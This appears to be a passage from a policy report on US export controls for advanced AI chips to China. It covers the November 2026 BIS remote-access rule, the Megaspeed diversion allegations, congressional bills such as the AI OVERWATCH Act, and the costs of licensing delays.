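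The guidance did not address renting. BIS addressed it in a rule released on 16 November 2026, but press accounts differed on the rule's status. The Wall Street Journal called it a "new proposed rule", as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, also wrote that the United States had "proposed" the controls.

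BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments and decides whether to amend it. It took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, and comments are due by 19 January 2027. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department used its ECRA powers to skip the usual advance notice.

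Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The 90-day period applies only to them, although Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule itself would take effect in 90 days.

### Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies

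Under the rule's first new requirement, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into an overseas data centre, in any country, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. The rule covers AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

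Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay within the limit:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

One more H200 brings the total to 12,000,656, which is over the limit. A data centre can hold at most 333 B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each.

The H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model had a combined TPP of about 32.4 million. A Chinese company renting just under the threshold would need about 2.7 times as long for the same training run, if its chips were equally efficient. The threshold therefore slows such a project but doesn't prevent it. BIS has also approved far more computing power for China itself. One licence for 75,000 H200s covers 99 times as much as the threshold.

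A company might try to stay under the limit by renting from several data centres. But the rule adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and balance work among themselves over a network. A developer would normally have to link sites to train one large model across them. Running a finished model at separate sites would be much easier, because each copy can answer users independently.

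The requirement also applies when a data centre changes its customers. If an operator in Germany buys chips for German users and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a licence then, even if it had no part in the original export. But the rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in the United States without a licence under this provision. This gives American sites an advantage over foreign ones.

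BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it did not consider them the same threat to national security. BIS could approve or deny an application to ship chips to a Chinese retailer for this purpose, but a published exemption covers a retailer that rents them abroad. The exemption is difficult to enforce because a company such as ByteDance both recommends videos and develops large AI models, and a data centre operator would need to know which of these ByteDance was using the chips for.

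The January rule kept a presumption of denial for licences to export AI chips to Chinese companies' own operations abroad. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of using restricted chips in Singapore, for example, if someone else owns them. That may be deliberate, since an independent owner can monitor the customer and cut off its access. However, BIS would depend on the owner to report misuse by a customer that pays it.

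### Licences for five more countries

Under the second requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS chose these countries because it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. No numerical test defines a higher-than-normal risk, so a data-centre company choosing between Brazil and Chile cannot be sure that Chile will stay off the list.

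Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These companies still need a licence if they rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

| Who receives the chips | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
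|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany or Malaysia | Licence, on BIS's reading | Licence |
| A German company that rents up to 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | No licence | No licence |
| A German company that rents more than that to them | No licence | Licence, case-by-case review |
| A Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers | No licence | Licence |
| An American company in Malaysia with only Malaysian customers | No licence | No licence if the exporter reports |

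The rule also makes it harder for a foundry to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled when the chip's designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. Otherwise a Chinese company could order its own chips through a designer in Singapore instead of buying Nvidia's.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The loophole for renting was BIS's own published position. In the new rule, BIS also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects, and Morrison Foerster considers those assertions "contestable". An operator that relied on BIS's old opinions could therefore face questions about past contracts as well as new ones.

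Thailand's vice minister for commerce said that her country did not want to be a hub for passing chips to China and promised to examine data centres more closely, Ang reports. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was still interim. Operators have to comply with it in the meantime, though they may hope for changes.

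### Who directed the rule

BIS normally writes export rules, but BIS (2026) stated in its press release that Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had directed and written this one. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

Press reports describe a long disagreement behind that sentence. According to Axios, as summarised by Inquisitr, Commerce had delayed action on renting for a year, although Treasury pressed for it and President Trump approved it three times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly worried about trade tensions with China. Politico inferred from the press release's wording that the White House had bypassed him. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Lutnick "holds the pen" on export controls.

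Bessent's description is legally correct. ECRA gives the main powers to the Secretary of Commerce, and BIS had to issue the rule for it to bind anyone. In practice, Lutnick's department could delay a rule the president had approved, and the White House could eventually have others write it. An exporter trying to predict the next rule therefore has to follow the disagreement between Treasury and Commerce as well as BIS's own statements. Trump told reporters that one of the two secretaries wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a confrontation, and that he understood both sides.

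Treasury has much less influence over how the rule is applied, because it does not review individual licence applications. If the reports are right, the department that resisted the rule now leads the case-by-case decisions and could approve most applications.

### Megaspeed

BIS could already restrict a suspicious buyer without new rules, by sending Nvidia an "is informed" letter about the company or putting the company on the Entity List. According to Nvidia, BIS had done neither for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, when Nvidia stopped supplying it in June 2025.

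US officials suspect that Megaspeed passed Nvidia chips to China. Ang reports allegations that the company channelled more than $7.5 billion of chip shipments to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. According to Inquisitr, which cites reports based on the Wall Street Journal, Megaspeed bought chips worth more than $4 billion and arranged orders worth nearly $12 billion for Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections.

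These totals do not match, and none of them shows where the chips ended up. Before November 2026, Megaspeed could legally rent chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers, but sending the chips to China would have required a licence.

Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in 2026 at the FBI's request and found unused server racks without their processors. This suggests the chips were never installed there, but not that they went to China. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November that it was checking whether chips brought into the country had been re-exported and, if so, whether the exports were lawful.

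Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on its own block list even though BIS had neither listed the company nor sent a letter. The block came a month after Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to a government timeline cited by Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. The request would have alerted Nvidia to a possible problem with Megaspeed, but did not require Nvidia to stop selling to it.

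In April 2025 officials used a letter to restrict sales of the H20 to every customer in China. The following month they were investigating Megaspeed, but according to Nvidia they did not use the same power to restrict sales to that company.

BIS may have had reason to wait, since a letter could have warned Megaspeed about the investigation, and an Entity List entry, which is public, certainly would have. But neither step requires enough proof to convict anyone in court. Waiting also left Nvidia to decide whether to give up a very large customer that a less cautious competitor could still supply.

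Gioino reports that Bessent has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns.

The lack of a formal warning helps Nvidia's defence but isn't enough on its own, since an exporter can break the rules by ignoring obvious signs of diversion. In a statement prepared for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, former chief executive Jensen Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws. Meeks said that by the end of the interview Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, without specifying that they came through Megaspeed. According to the committee's Republican majority, Huang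 did not know or could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or why it stopped selling to the company.

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, then asked Lutnick for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS had issued since 1 January 2025. Scott could check Nvidia's account against the list, which could also show whether BIS had warned any of Megaspeed's other suppliers.

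## Bills to let Congress check licence decisions

Scott had to ask Lutnick for the letters because BIS is not required to show Congress its decisions on individual companies as it makes them. A committee can request licence records, but it may not read them until months after BIS has issued the licences. Since December 2025, members of both parties have backed bills that would require advance notice to Congress of chip sales to China, or forbid BIS to approve some of those sales.

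### The chips in the AI OVERWATCH Act

Ten days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, Brian Mast and six other House Republicans introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would write into law a licence requirement for exports of data-centre AI chips to Chinese companies, wherever they operate. That requirement currently rests on BIS rules, which the agency can change without consulting the public.

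The bill uses BIS's existing limits on TPP and performance density, and adds limits on memory and link speed. A chip is covered if its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, its links run at 1,100 or more, or the two add up to at least 1,700. An engineer could use these figures to calculate whether a chip is covered, whereas Nvidia's account of the H20 letter mentions a "combination" of speeds without explaining it. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) summarised the bill as covering any processor at least as capable as the H20.

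The House Foreign Affairs Committee later added a class of "restricted" chips, for which BIS must refuse every application. The fullest version is an amendment that Mast offered to the annual defence bill in June 2026, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It restricts a data-centre chip that meets any of these tests:

- Its TPP is 21,000 or more.
- Its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 21 or more.
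- Its maker first marketed it after 1 January 2026, and it reaches BIS's older limits, such as a TPP of 4,800.

| Chip | TPP | Treatment under the June text |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | BIS may approve after notifying Congress |
| H200 | 15,832 | BIS may approve after notifying Congress |
| B200 | 36,000 | BIS must deny |
| A half-speed B200 launched in 2027 | 18,000 | BIS must deny |

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its density is 19.4, just under the limit. The third test would stop Nvidia from designing a slower Blackwell chip for China, an idea Trump raised in August 2025. Under the bill, BIS also could not open case-by-case review to Blackwell by raising the thresholds in its January rule.

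Under the June text, the Blackwell ban would not expire by itself, although press reports call it temporary. BIS could change the limits only once 24 months had passed since the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy on AI competition with China. It would also have to consult two committees, find no harm to national security and win a majority vote in the Operating Committee. Commerce would therefore need support from other departments to loosen the ban.

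The June text would also cancel all existing licences for covered chips, including those for the H200. Until two weeks after Congress received the strategy, BIS would have to refuse every new application within one business day. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so a Commerce Secretary could stop H200 sales by putting off writing it.

### Thirty days' notice

Once that freeze ended, BIS would have to send each application and proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving it. The notice would include the buyer's name, the number of chips and the licence conditions. The agencies should finish an undisputed application within 39 days, so the 30-day wait would bring the total to 69 days. If BIS sent the notice between 10 July and 7 September, the wait would be 60 days and the total 99.

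BIS would also have to certify several things about the sale and send the analysis behind them. The June text requires it to certify that:

- enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer has not supported, and will not support, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly
- the government has no information indicating that the buyer does so
- the sale will not harm the US defence industrial base, including the supply of chips to American users
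- the sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power
- the sale will not harm national security.

These certifications might restrict BIS more than the notice would. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is government information about the buyer, so BIS could hardly make the second certification for Tencent or Alibaba. Because any large shipment adds to China's installed computing power, a strict official could refuse to make the fourth certification for any of them. But BIS would be certifying its own decisions. The bill would become part of ECRA, so that Act's exemption from ordinary court review would probably apply, and objections would come mainly from Congress.

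BIS had approved 21 licences by 11 May 2026, but the committee did not publish the records until November. Under the bill, its members would have seen names such as New Matrix before approval and could have asked who owned the company. Other exporters would still learn little, because the bill does not make the notices public. A resolution to block a sale could disclose only the buyer and the type and number of chips.

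### Blocking a licence, and the precedent of arms sales

Under the House texts, BIS could not issue a licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within 30 days. A joint resolution has the force of law, so after both chambers pass it, either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. The Constitution gives the president ten days to decide, not counting Sundays. If the president used all ten, the two chambers would have about 18 days to pass the resolution, less any time they needed to override a veto.

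The original bill sped up these resolutions by borrowing the Senate's rules from a 1976 arms export law and giving the resolutions priority in the House. Mast's June text omits both provisions, so party leaders could prevent a vote by not scheduling one. It also extends BIS's summer wait to 60 days without extending the 30-day deadline for the resolution. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced with four colleagues in April, keeps the waiting period but has no blocking clause. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against a sale, as it can now.

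Supporters compare the bill with congressional review of arms sales. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that endorsed it, wrote that the bill would apply "the same oversight process used since 1976" to AI chips. That process has rarely stopped a sale, and Congress has never blocked one by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate did not override those vetoes either.

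Congressional review has more influence before a vote than through the vote itself. Reagan removed Stinger missiles from the Saudi arms package to win support, and the State Department usually consults committee leaders informally before it notifies Congress of a major sale. BIS might likewise cut a chip order or drop a doubtful intermediary to avoid a public fight. This would give a few committee leaders influence over licences without any published criteria, and exporters would have to predict those leaders' views too.

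The comparison with arms sales is also inexact. Congress reviews only arms sales above certain values, and the president can waive the waiting period in an emergency. The June text has no minimum quantity and no emergency waiver. Most arms buyers are friendly governments that a refusal would offend, whereas many members of Congress already oppose selling AI chips to China. Congress might therefore vote against a chip sale more readily, but blocking it would still take two-thirds of each chamber if the president wanted it to go ahead.

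### The White House objection and the committee vote

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, opposed the bill in January 2026. He endorsed a social media post claiming that the bill "handicaps Trump’s ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Mast replied that he wanted to build on Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips. He added that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s, but "I advise the opposite".

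Sacks had a point about Blackwell, because the bill would stop Trump from offering China these chips in a trade or selling them in response to a sudden Chinese advance. Mast could reply that Trump had already excluded Blackwell from his December offer, so the bill would make the president's position more durable. A legal ban can even help in negotiations, because Beijing gains nothing by pressing a president for a concession he cannot legally make.

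The objection is weaker for the H200, because the president could veto any resolution against a sale. But Mast's reply doesn't account for the freeze and the cancelled licences, which would stop sales that Trump had approved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also says in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) that the bill would put important security requirements of the January rule into law. The June text addresses military users and American supply, but leaves out the rule's volume cap and its tests in American laboratories.

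On 21 January the committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. The Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick voted against it without explaining why at the meeting, and Darrell Issa, another Republican, voted "present". Mast said he had based part of the revised text on technical assistance from the Trump administration, although the White House opposed the bill.

Issa warned that the bill would make Congress a regulator, and "Congress is not a good regulator". He suggested moving the congressional review to the start of the application process. That would save time, because Congress and the agencies could work in parallel. But Congress would then review what the exporter asked for, which can be very different from what BIS is willing to approve. In Tencent's case, Congress would have seen a request for 445,000 chips instead of a licence for 75,000.

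Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, supported Mast's bill because it would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years and delay H200 sales. In December 2025 he had introduced a stricter bill that would ban H200 sales to China. Under that bill, exporters could predict the result whoever the buyer was, but officials could not approve even a harmless sale. The committee had not voted on Meeks's bill when it approved Mast's.

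### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have put American customers ahead of Chinese ones. A version printed by the House Rules Committee (2025) included a policy of denying licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The H200 is far above that threshold, so the policy favoured refusing it even if no American customer wanted one. Officials would also have restricted exports of weaker chips while American companies were "waiting and unable to acquire those same chips".

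Congress left the measure out of the defence law for fiscal 2026. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A month later, BIS adopted a similar idea in its January rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. A statute would bind officials more tightly, because BIS can make exceptions to its own rule or rewrite it.

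The idea makes sense during a shortage, when an American company might have bought any chip sent to China. It does little for security once supply catches up, because a chip that no American company wants can be just as useful to the Chinese military.

### Tracking chips after export

The Chip Security Act deals with diversion. Faisal reports that the bill would require Commerce to make companies either track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or keep checks on stocks of them. A 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required location verification within a year and made licence holders notify BIS of certain problems. It also called for a study of how easily someone could disable or tamper with the tracking, and what it would cost to do so on a large scale.

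Representative Bill Huizenga offered a newer text in June 2026 as another House Rules Committee amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Under it, Commerce would first work with State, Defense, Energy and the public to assess possible tracking methods. This would give officials more say over the technology than a fixed requirement would.

In either form, the bill would leave licence decisions to BIS but give it better evidence for later ones, since officials could compare a chip's location with the one in the application. An exporter such as Nvidia could use the same evidence to show that a customer had kept its chips. Tracking would not show who was using the chips over a network, and it could deter buyers. Nvidia has already blamed such proposals for Beijing's public questions about the H20.

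Nvidia has started to adopt tracking even though no law requires it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

### Reports after the decision

The 2025 law requires annual reports to Congress on applications to supply listed companies, but it does not change officials' powers. Congress no longer has to request this information. When McCaul requested the Huawei data in 2020, it took more than six months to arrive.

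But an annual report comes too late for Congress to influence most of the decisions it covers. It also leaves out the H200 licences, so Congress still depends on committee requests or a new law to learn about those.

### The defence bill in December 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act sets US defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members often attach bills to it that might not pass alone. The House approved its fiscal 2027 version in July, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

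Faisal reports that by early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to the final package and needed only Tim Scott's approval. Scott gave it on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this his first signal of support for the bills. The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

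| Measure | Effect on officials' discretion | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act, Blackwell | Removes it for at least 18 months | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, H200 | Exposes each decision in advance and lets Congress try to block it | Same |
| Chip Security Act | Limits the choice of safeguards, but not of buyers | Same |
| GAIN AI Act | Limits it while American buyers are waiting | Left out of the fiscal 2026 defence law |
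| Meeks's bill | Removes it for the H200 | No committee vote by 21 January 2026 |
| 2025 reporting law | Exposes some past decisions | In force |

Faisal puts the Blackwell ban at 18 months, which is shorter than the period in Mast's June text. The new version would also cover Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. If it became law, BIS alone could no longer reverse its November policy on renting. Faisal adds that Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The value of that power depends largely on whether negotiators restored the fast procedure from the original bill.

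As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final text. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reports that Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called on Congress to pass export-control legislation "before the end of the year". Both chambers must still vote on the bill and Trump must sign it. Trump could veto the package over the chip provisions, but that would hold up the whole defence bill. He vetoed the defence bill for fiscal 2021 over other matters, and Congress overrode him.

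### Hearings and subpoenas

Congress can also question officials under its existing powers. Lutnick first agreed to testify publicly on 10 December, then withdrew, according to *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing* (Faisal, 2026). He next accepted a private interview, and later agreed to a public hearing on the 17th. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee authorised Scott to issue a subpoena if Lutnick fails to appear. No senator objected aloud, although Lutnick serves in the cabinet of a president from the majority party.

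Senators are likely to ask Lutnick whether he delayed action against Megaspeed and how his department weighed security warnings when it cleared sales to China, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026). Scott's request for all "is informed" letters since January 2025 could produce firmer evidence than testimony. Two House committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the 253-page record they published of Jensen Huang's interview.

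Hearings can still bring out facts that licence records would not contain. Senator Andy Kim said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified to having direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before the department issued them. By Kim's account, Teter had also shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. If Kim's account is accurate, Nvidia and some of its Chinese customers could predict BIS's decisions much better than competitors without such access, who would have learned of the rules only when BIS released them.

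## The costs of unpredictability and the uses of flexibility

The H200 licences are a few dozen of the tens of thousands of decisions that BIS makes each year. Its wider record shows how long exporters to China wait for an answer, and how much that wait can change while the published rules stay the same.

### Applications for China

BIS decided 189,814 licence applications in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, including 24,048 for exports to China, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024). It approved 17,801 of the China applications, or 74%. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 2* calculates that China's approval rate would be about 20 percentage points higher if it excluded applications that BIS returned without action. Orders from China were also unusually large. China accounted for 12% of applications in fiscal 2022 but 61% of their value ($204.8 billion of $335.9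 billion), according to CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1*.

Applications to export to China took about twice as long as the average application. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, told Congress that they took an average of 77 days, against about 40 for all cases, the South China Morning Post reported. Another BIS official, Thea Rozman Kendler, put the 2022 averages at about 90 days and 43, according to UrduPoint's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022*. Estevez's figures seem to cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2022, while Kendler's probably cover the calendar year, which includes the first months of the AI chip controls.

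The inspector general's staff examined 76 of the approvals for China and found none that broke the EAR, according to *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. With a sample that small, up to about 4% of all the approvals could have been improper. The EAR also often allow officials either to approve or to refuse an application, so an approval can be lawful even if they refused a nearly identical application a month earlier.

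### The slowdown

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 85% of the applications it processed in fiscal 2023, returned 13% without action and denied 2%, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*. Since then it has become slower and processed fewer applications. The totals below cover all destinations because the bureau's latest report does not give separate totals for China.

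| Period | Applications processed | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 |
| Calendar 2024 | Not in the latest report | 60 |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 |

Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick and Kessler in July 2026 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had slowed its licensing "to a trickle". She compared the 62 days that licensing took in 2025 with the 38 days it took in 2023. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives a figure of 60 days for 2024, which weakens her comparison because 22 of the 24 extra days came before Trump returned to office. BIS also points out that the government shut down for 43 days in late 2025.

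But the averages include only applications that BIS has finished. An application that has waited a year doesn't raise the average until someone decides it. Soon after Trump took office in 2025, BIS told its licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause was still in effect in March, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report. By August thousands of applications were stalled, according to sources in Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025). The lawyers Timura and Toussaint wrote in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026) that processing times were the highest in more than 30 years.

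The averages also mix very different goods, so they are weak evidence of how BIS treats chips. About a third of the applications in fiscal 2023 were for less sensitive military items, such as aircraft parts, and BIS approved 92% of those.

Two surveys in 2026 give a better idea of how long licence reviews take, though each drew on only 31 companies. CSIS surveyed exporters early in the year for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, and about two-thirds of them were in the semiconductor industry. The median review took 210 days for the 20 companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for seven others. In July the US-China Business Council surveyed firms in several industries. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026) reports that 31% of them had licences pending for one to two years.

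Both surveys reached companies through business groups that want faster licensing, and CSIS concedes that firms with bad experiences were more likely to answer. The results therefore do not describe a typical application, but they make it hard to dismiss waits of many months as isolated cases. Several CSIS respondents believed that BIS was holding applications for China at the final stage until its leaders settled on a policy. The EAR do not stop the 90-day count for that kind of delay.

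Bloomberg's sources blamed staff losses and control from the top. BIS's head count had fallen by 101 people, or 19%, since 2024, and at least 15 licensing officers had left. The sources said Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which his predecessors rarely did. Another person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that closer control had caused a backlog, and said exporters had filed 15% fewer applications in 2025. Lower demand would explain much of the fall in the number processed but not longer waits, because fewer applications should have shortened the queue.

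The White House defended the closer review as an end to "rubberstamping". As evidence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites its decisions on Entity List companies. It issued only 16 new licences to supply them in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 in four years under the Biden administration, or about 390 per nine months. Most of the earlier licences were for supplies to Huawei and SMIC. Yet judging by their titles, none of the rule changes BIS lists for January to September 2025 set a new review policy for either company. A supplier that had planned on the old approval rate would have been badly wrong, and would have found no warning in the published rules.

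Most new money has gone to enforcement. BIS's budget rose by 23% for fiscal 2026, mainly to pay for investigators, and in July Kessler asked Congress for another $215 million and more than 300 enforcement officers, according to Legis1. Those officers do not process licences. In November, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) still described the Commerce Department as stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

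### What a slow answer costs a chip company

A company that designs chips has to order them from a foundry many months before delivery. If the sale needs a licence, the company can start production before it knows whether it may export the chips, or it can wait and deliver late.

Suppose a Chinese buyer orders $100 million of chips that cost $60 million to make and take nine months to produce. The seller applies for a licence on the first day. If BIS refuses, the seller can sell finished chips elsewhere for $20 million. For every month of delay beyond the ninth, the buyer pays $3 million less, because newer chips are coming out.

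If the company starts production at once and BIS decides within nine months, approval brings a profit of $40 million and refusal a loss of $40 million. With a chance *p* of approval, the order is worth on average, in millions of dollars:

40*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 80*p* − 40

If the company waits for a decision, a refusal costs it nothing, but an approval is worth less. If approval takes three months, the company delivers in month 12 at a price of $91 million and makes a profit of $31 million. If it takes seven months, about the median for China in the CSIS survey, the profit falls to $19 million.

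| Chance of approval | Produce at once | Wait, decision after 3 months | Wait, decision after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $32.0 million | $27.9 million | $17.1 million |
| 60% | $8.0 million | $18.6 million | $11.4 million |
| 30% | −$16.0 million | $9.3 million | $5.7 million |

Delay hurts most when the company is too unsure of approval to begin production. With a 90% chance of approval, the company starts production at once, and it makes no difference whether the review takes three months or seven. With a 60% chance, it does better by waiting for the decision, so the four extra months cost it $7.2 million, or 39% of the order's value. If the review takes a full year, a 60% chance of approval leaves the order worth less than $3 million whether the company starts at once or waits.

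Whether early production is worthwhile also depends on profit margins. In the example, the chance of approval must be above 50%. If the chips cost $25 million to make instead of $60 million, which would match Nvidia's gross margin, and the company could still recover a third of that cost, the threshold would be 18%. Nvidia could therefore afford to build stock for China at a lower chance of approval than a competitor with thinner margins could accept.

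More than half of the companies in the CSIS survey said that licensing delays had lost them business, and several had stopped pursuing some sales. In Zheng's survey, 73% reported losing sales to Chinese competitors. Of the companies with pending licences, 82% said that suppliers outside the United States offered comparable goods. If they are right, delay costs American suppliers money and does little for security, since the Chinese buyer gets an equivalent product anyway. But exporters have an interest in calling foreign goods comparable, and officials and their critics disagree about whether the H200 has a foreign equivalent.

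### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, analysed the choice between precise laws (rules) and open-ended ones (standards) in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguished them by when officials work out what the law requires. Officials decide how fast is too fast before anyone drives if the law sets a limit of 55 miles an hour, but afterwards, case by case, if it bans driving at an excessive speed.

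Rules take more work to write than standards, because officials must study the problem in advance, but they are easier to apply, both for the officials who judge each case and for the people who have to predict the result. The more often similar cases arise, the stronger the argument for a rule, since officials only have to write it once.

Suppose a rule on some question about chip buyers would take BIS 2,000 hours to write and save its staff 20 hours on each application. BIS would recover the time spent writing it after 100 applications, about as many as it expected the January policy to bring in each year. If the rule also saved each exporter 50 hours of preparation, the combined savings would exceed the writing time after 29 applications. But BIS had to revise its 2022 chip limits after a year. A rule that lasts only one year has to save enough time within that year to justify writing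 it, so fast-changing technology weakens the case for rules even where applications are frequent.

Kaplow's analysis therefore favours rules for some parts of a licence decision and standards for others. The power of an H200 is the same in every application, and BIS already measures it by rule. A buyer's ties to the military vary from case to case, so a standard suits them better. The nine licences for exactly 75,000 chips each suggest that a rule would suit the number of chips per buyer, since officials had already done the work of writing one if they had settled on that ceiling.

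Standards can also become more like rules over time, as decided cases show people what to expect. Kaplow treats this as one way to get the benefits of both. But US licences are confidential, which prevents most applicants from learning from earlier decisions.

### The case for discretion and the objections

The most obvious reason to give officials discretion is that engineers can design chips around published limits, as they did with the A800, the H800 and the H20. It is harder to design around an official's judgement of a chip's overall usefulness. But that judgement requires technical knowledge, which BIS has been losing. The bureau used to get advice from six committees of industry experts, and such advisers helped it define total processing performance in 2023. Zheng reports that it has cut most of the committees' meetings since 2025.

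Discretion over technology also rewards lobbying. According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, Kessler told companies that brought up delays to call him to get a licence approved. Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood. A small exporter may have no such connections. Companies also lobby over rules, but a published rule applies to their competitors too, and anyone can read the result.

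Secret information about buyers is a better reason for discretion. Officials may know from intelligence that a cloud company works for the Chinese military, but they cannot put that in a regulation. Detailed public criteria would also help front companies pass review. In fiscal 2023, a BIS unit that gathers information on foreign parties contributed to reviews of 629 applications, about 1.7% of the total. According to FDD (2026), Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had screened H200 buyers on national-security grounds and refused some orders, but he did not specify what the screening involved.

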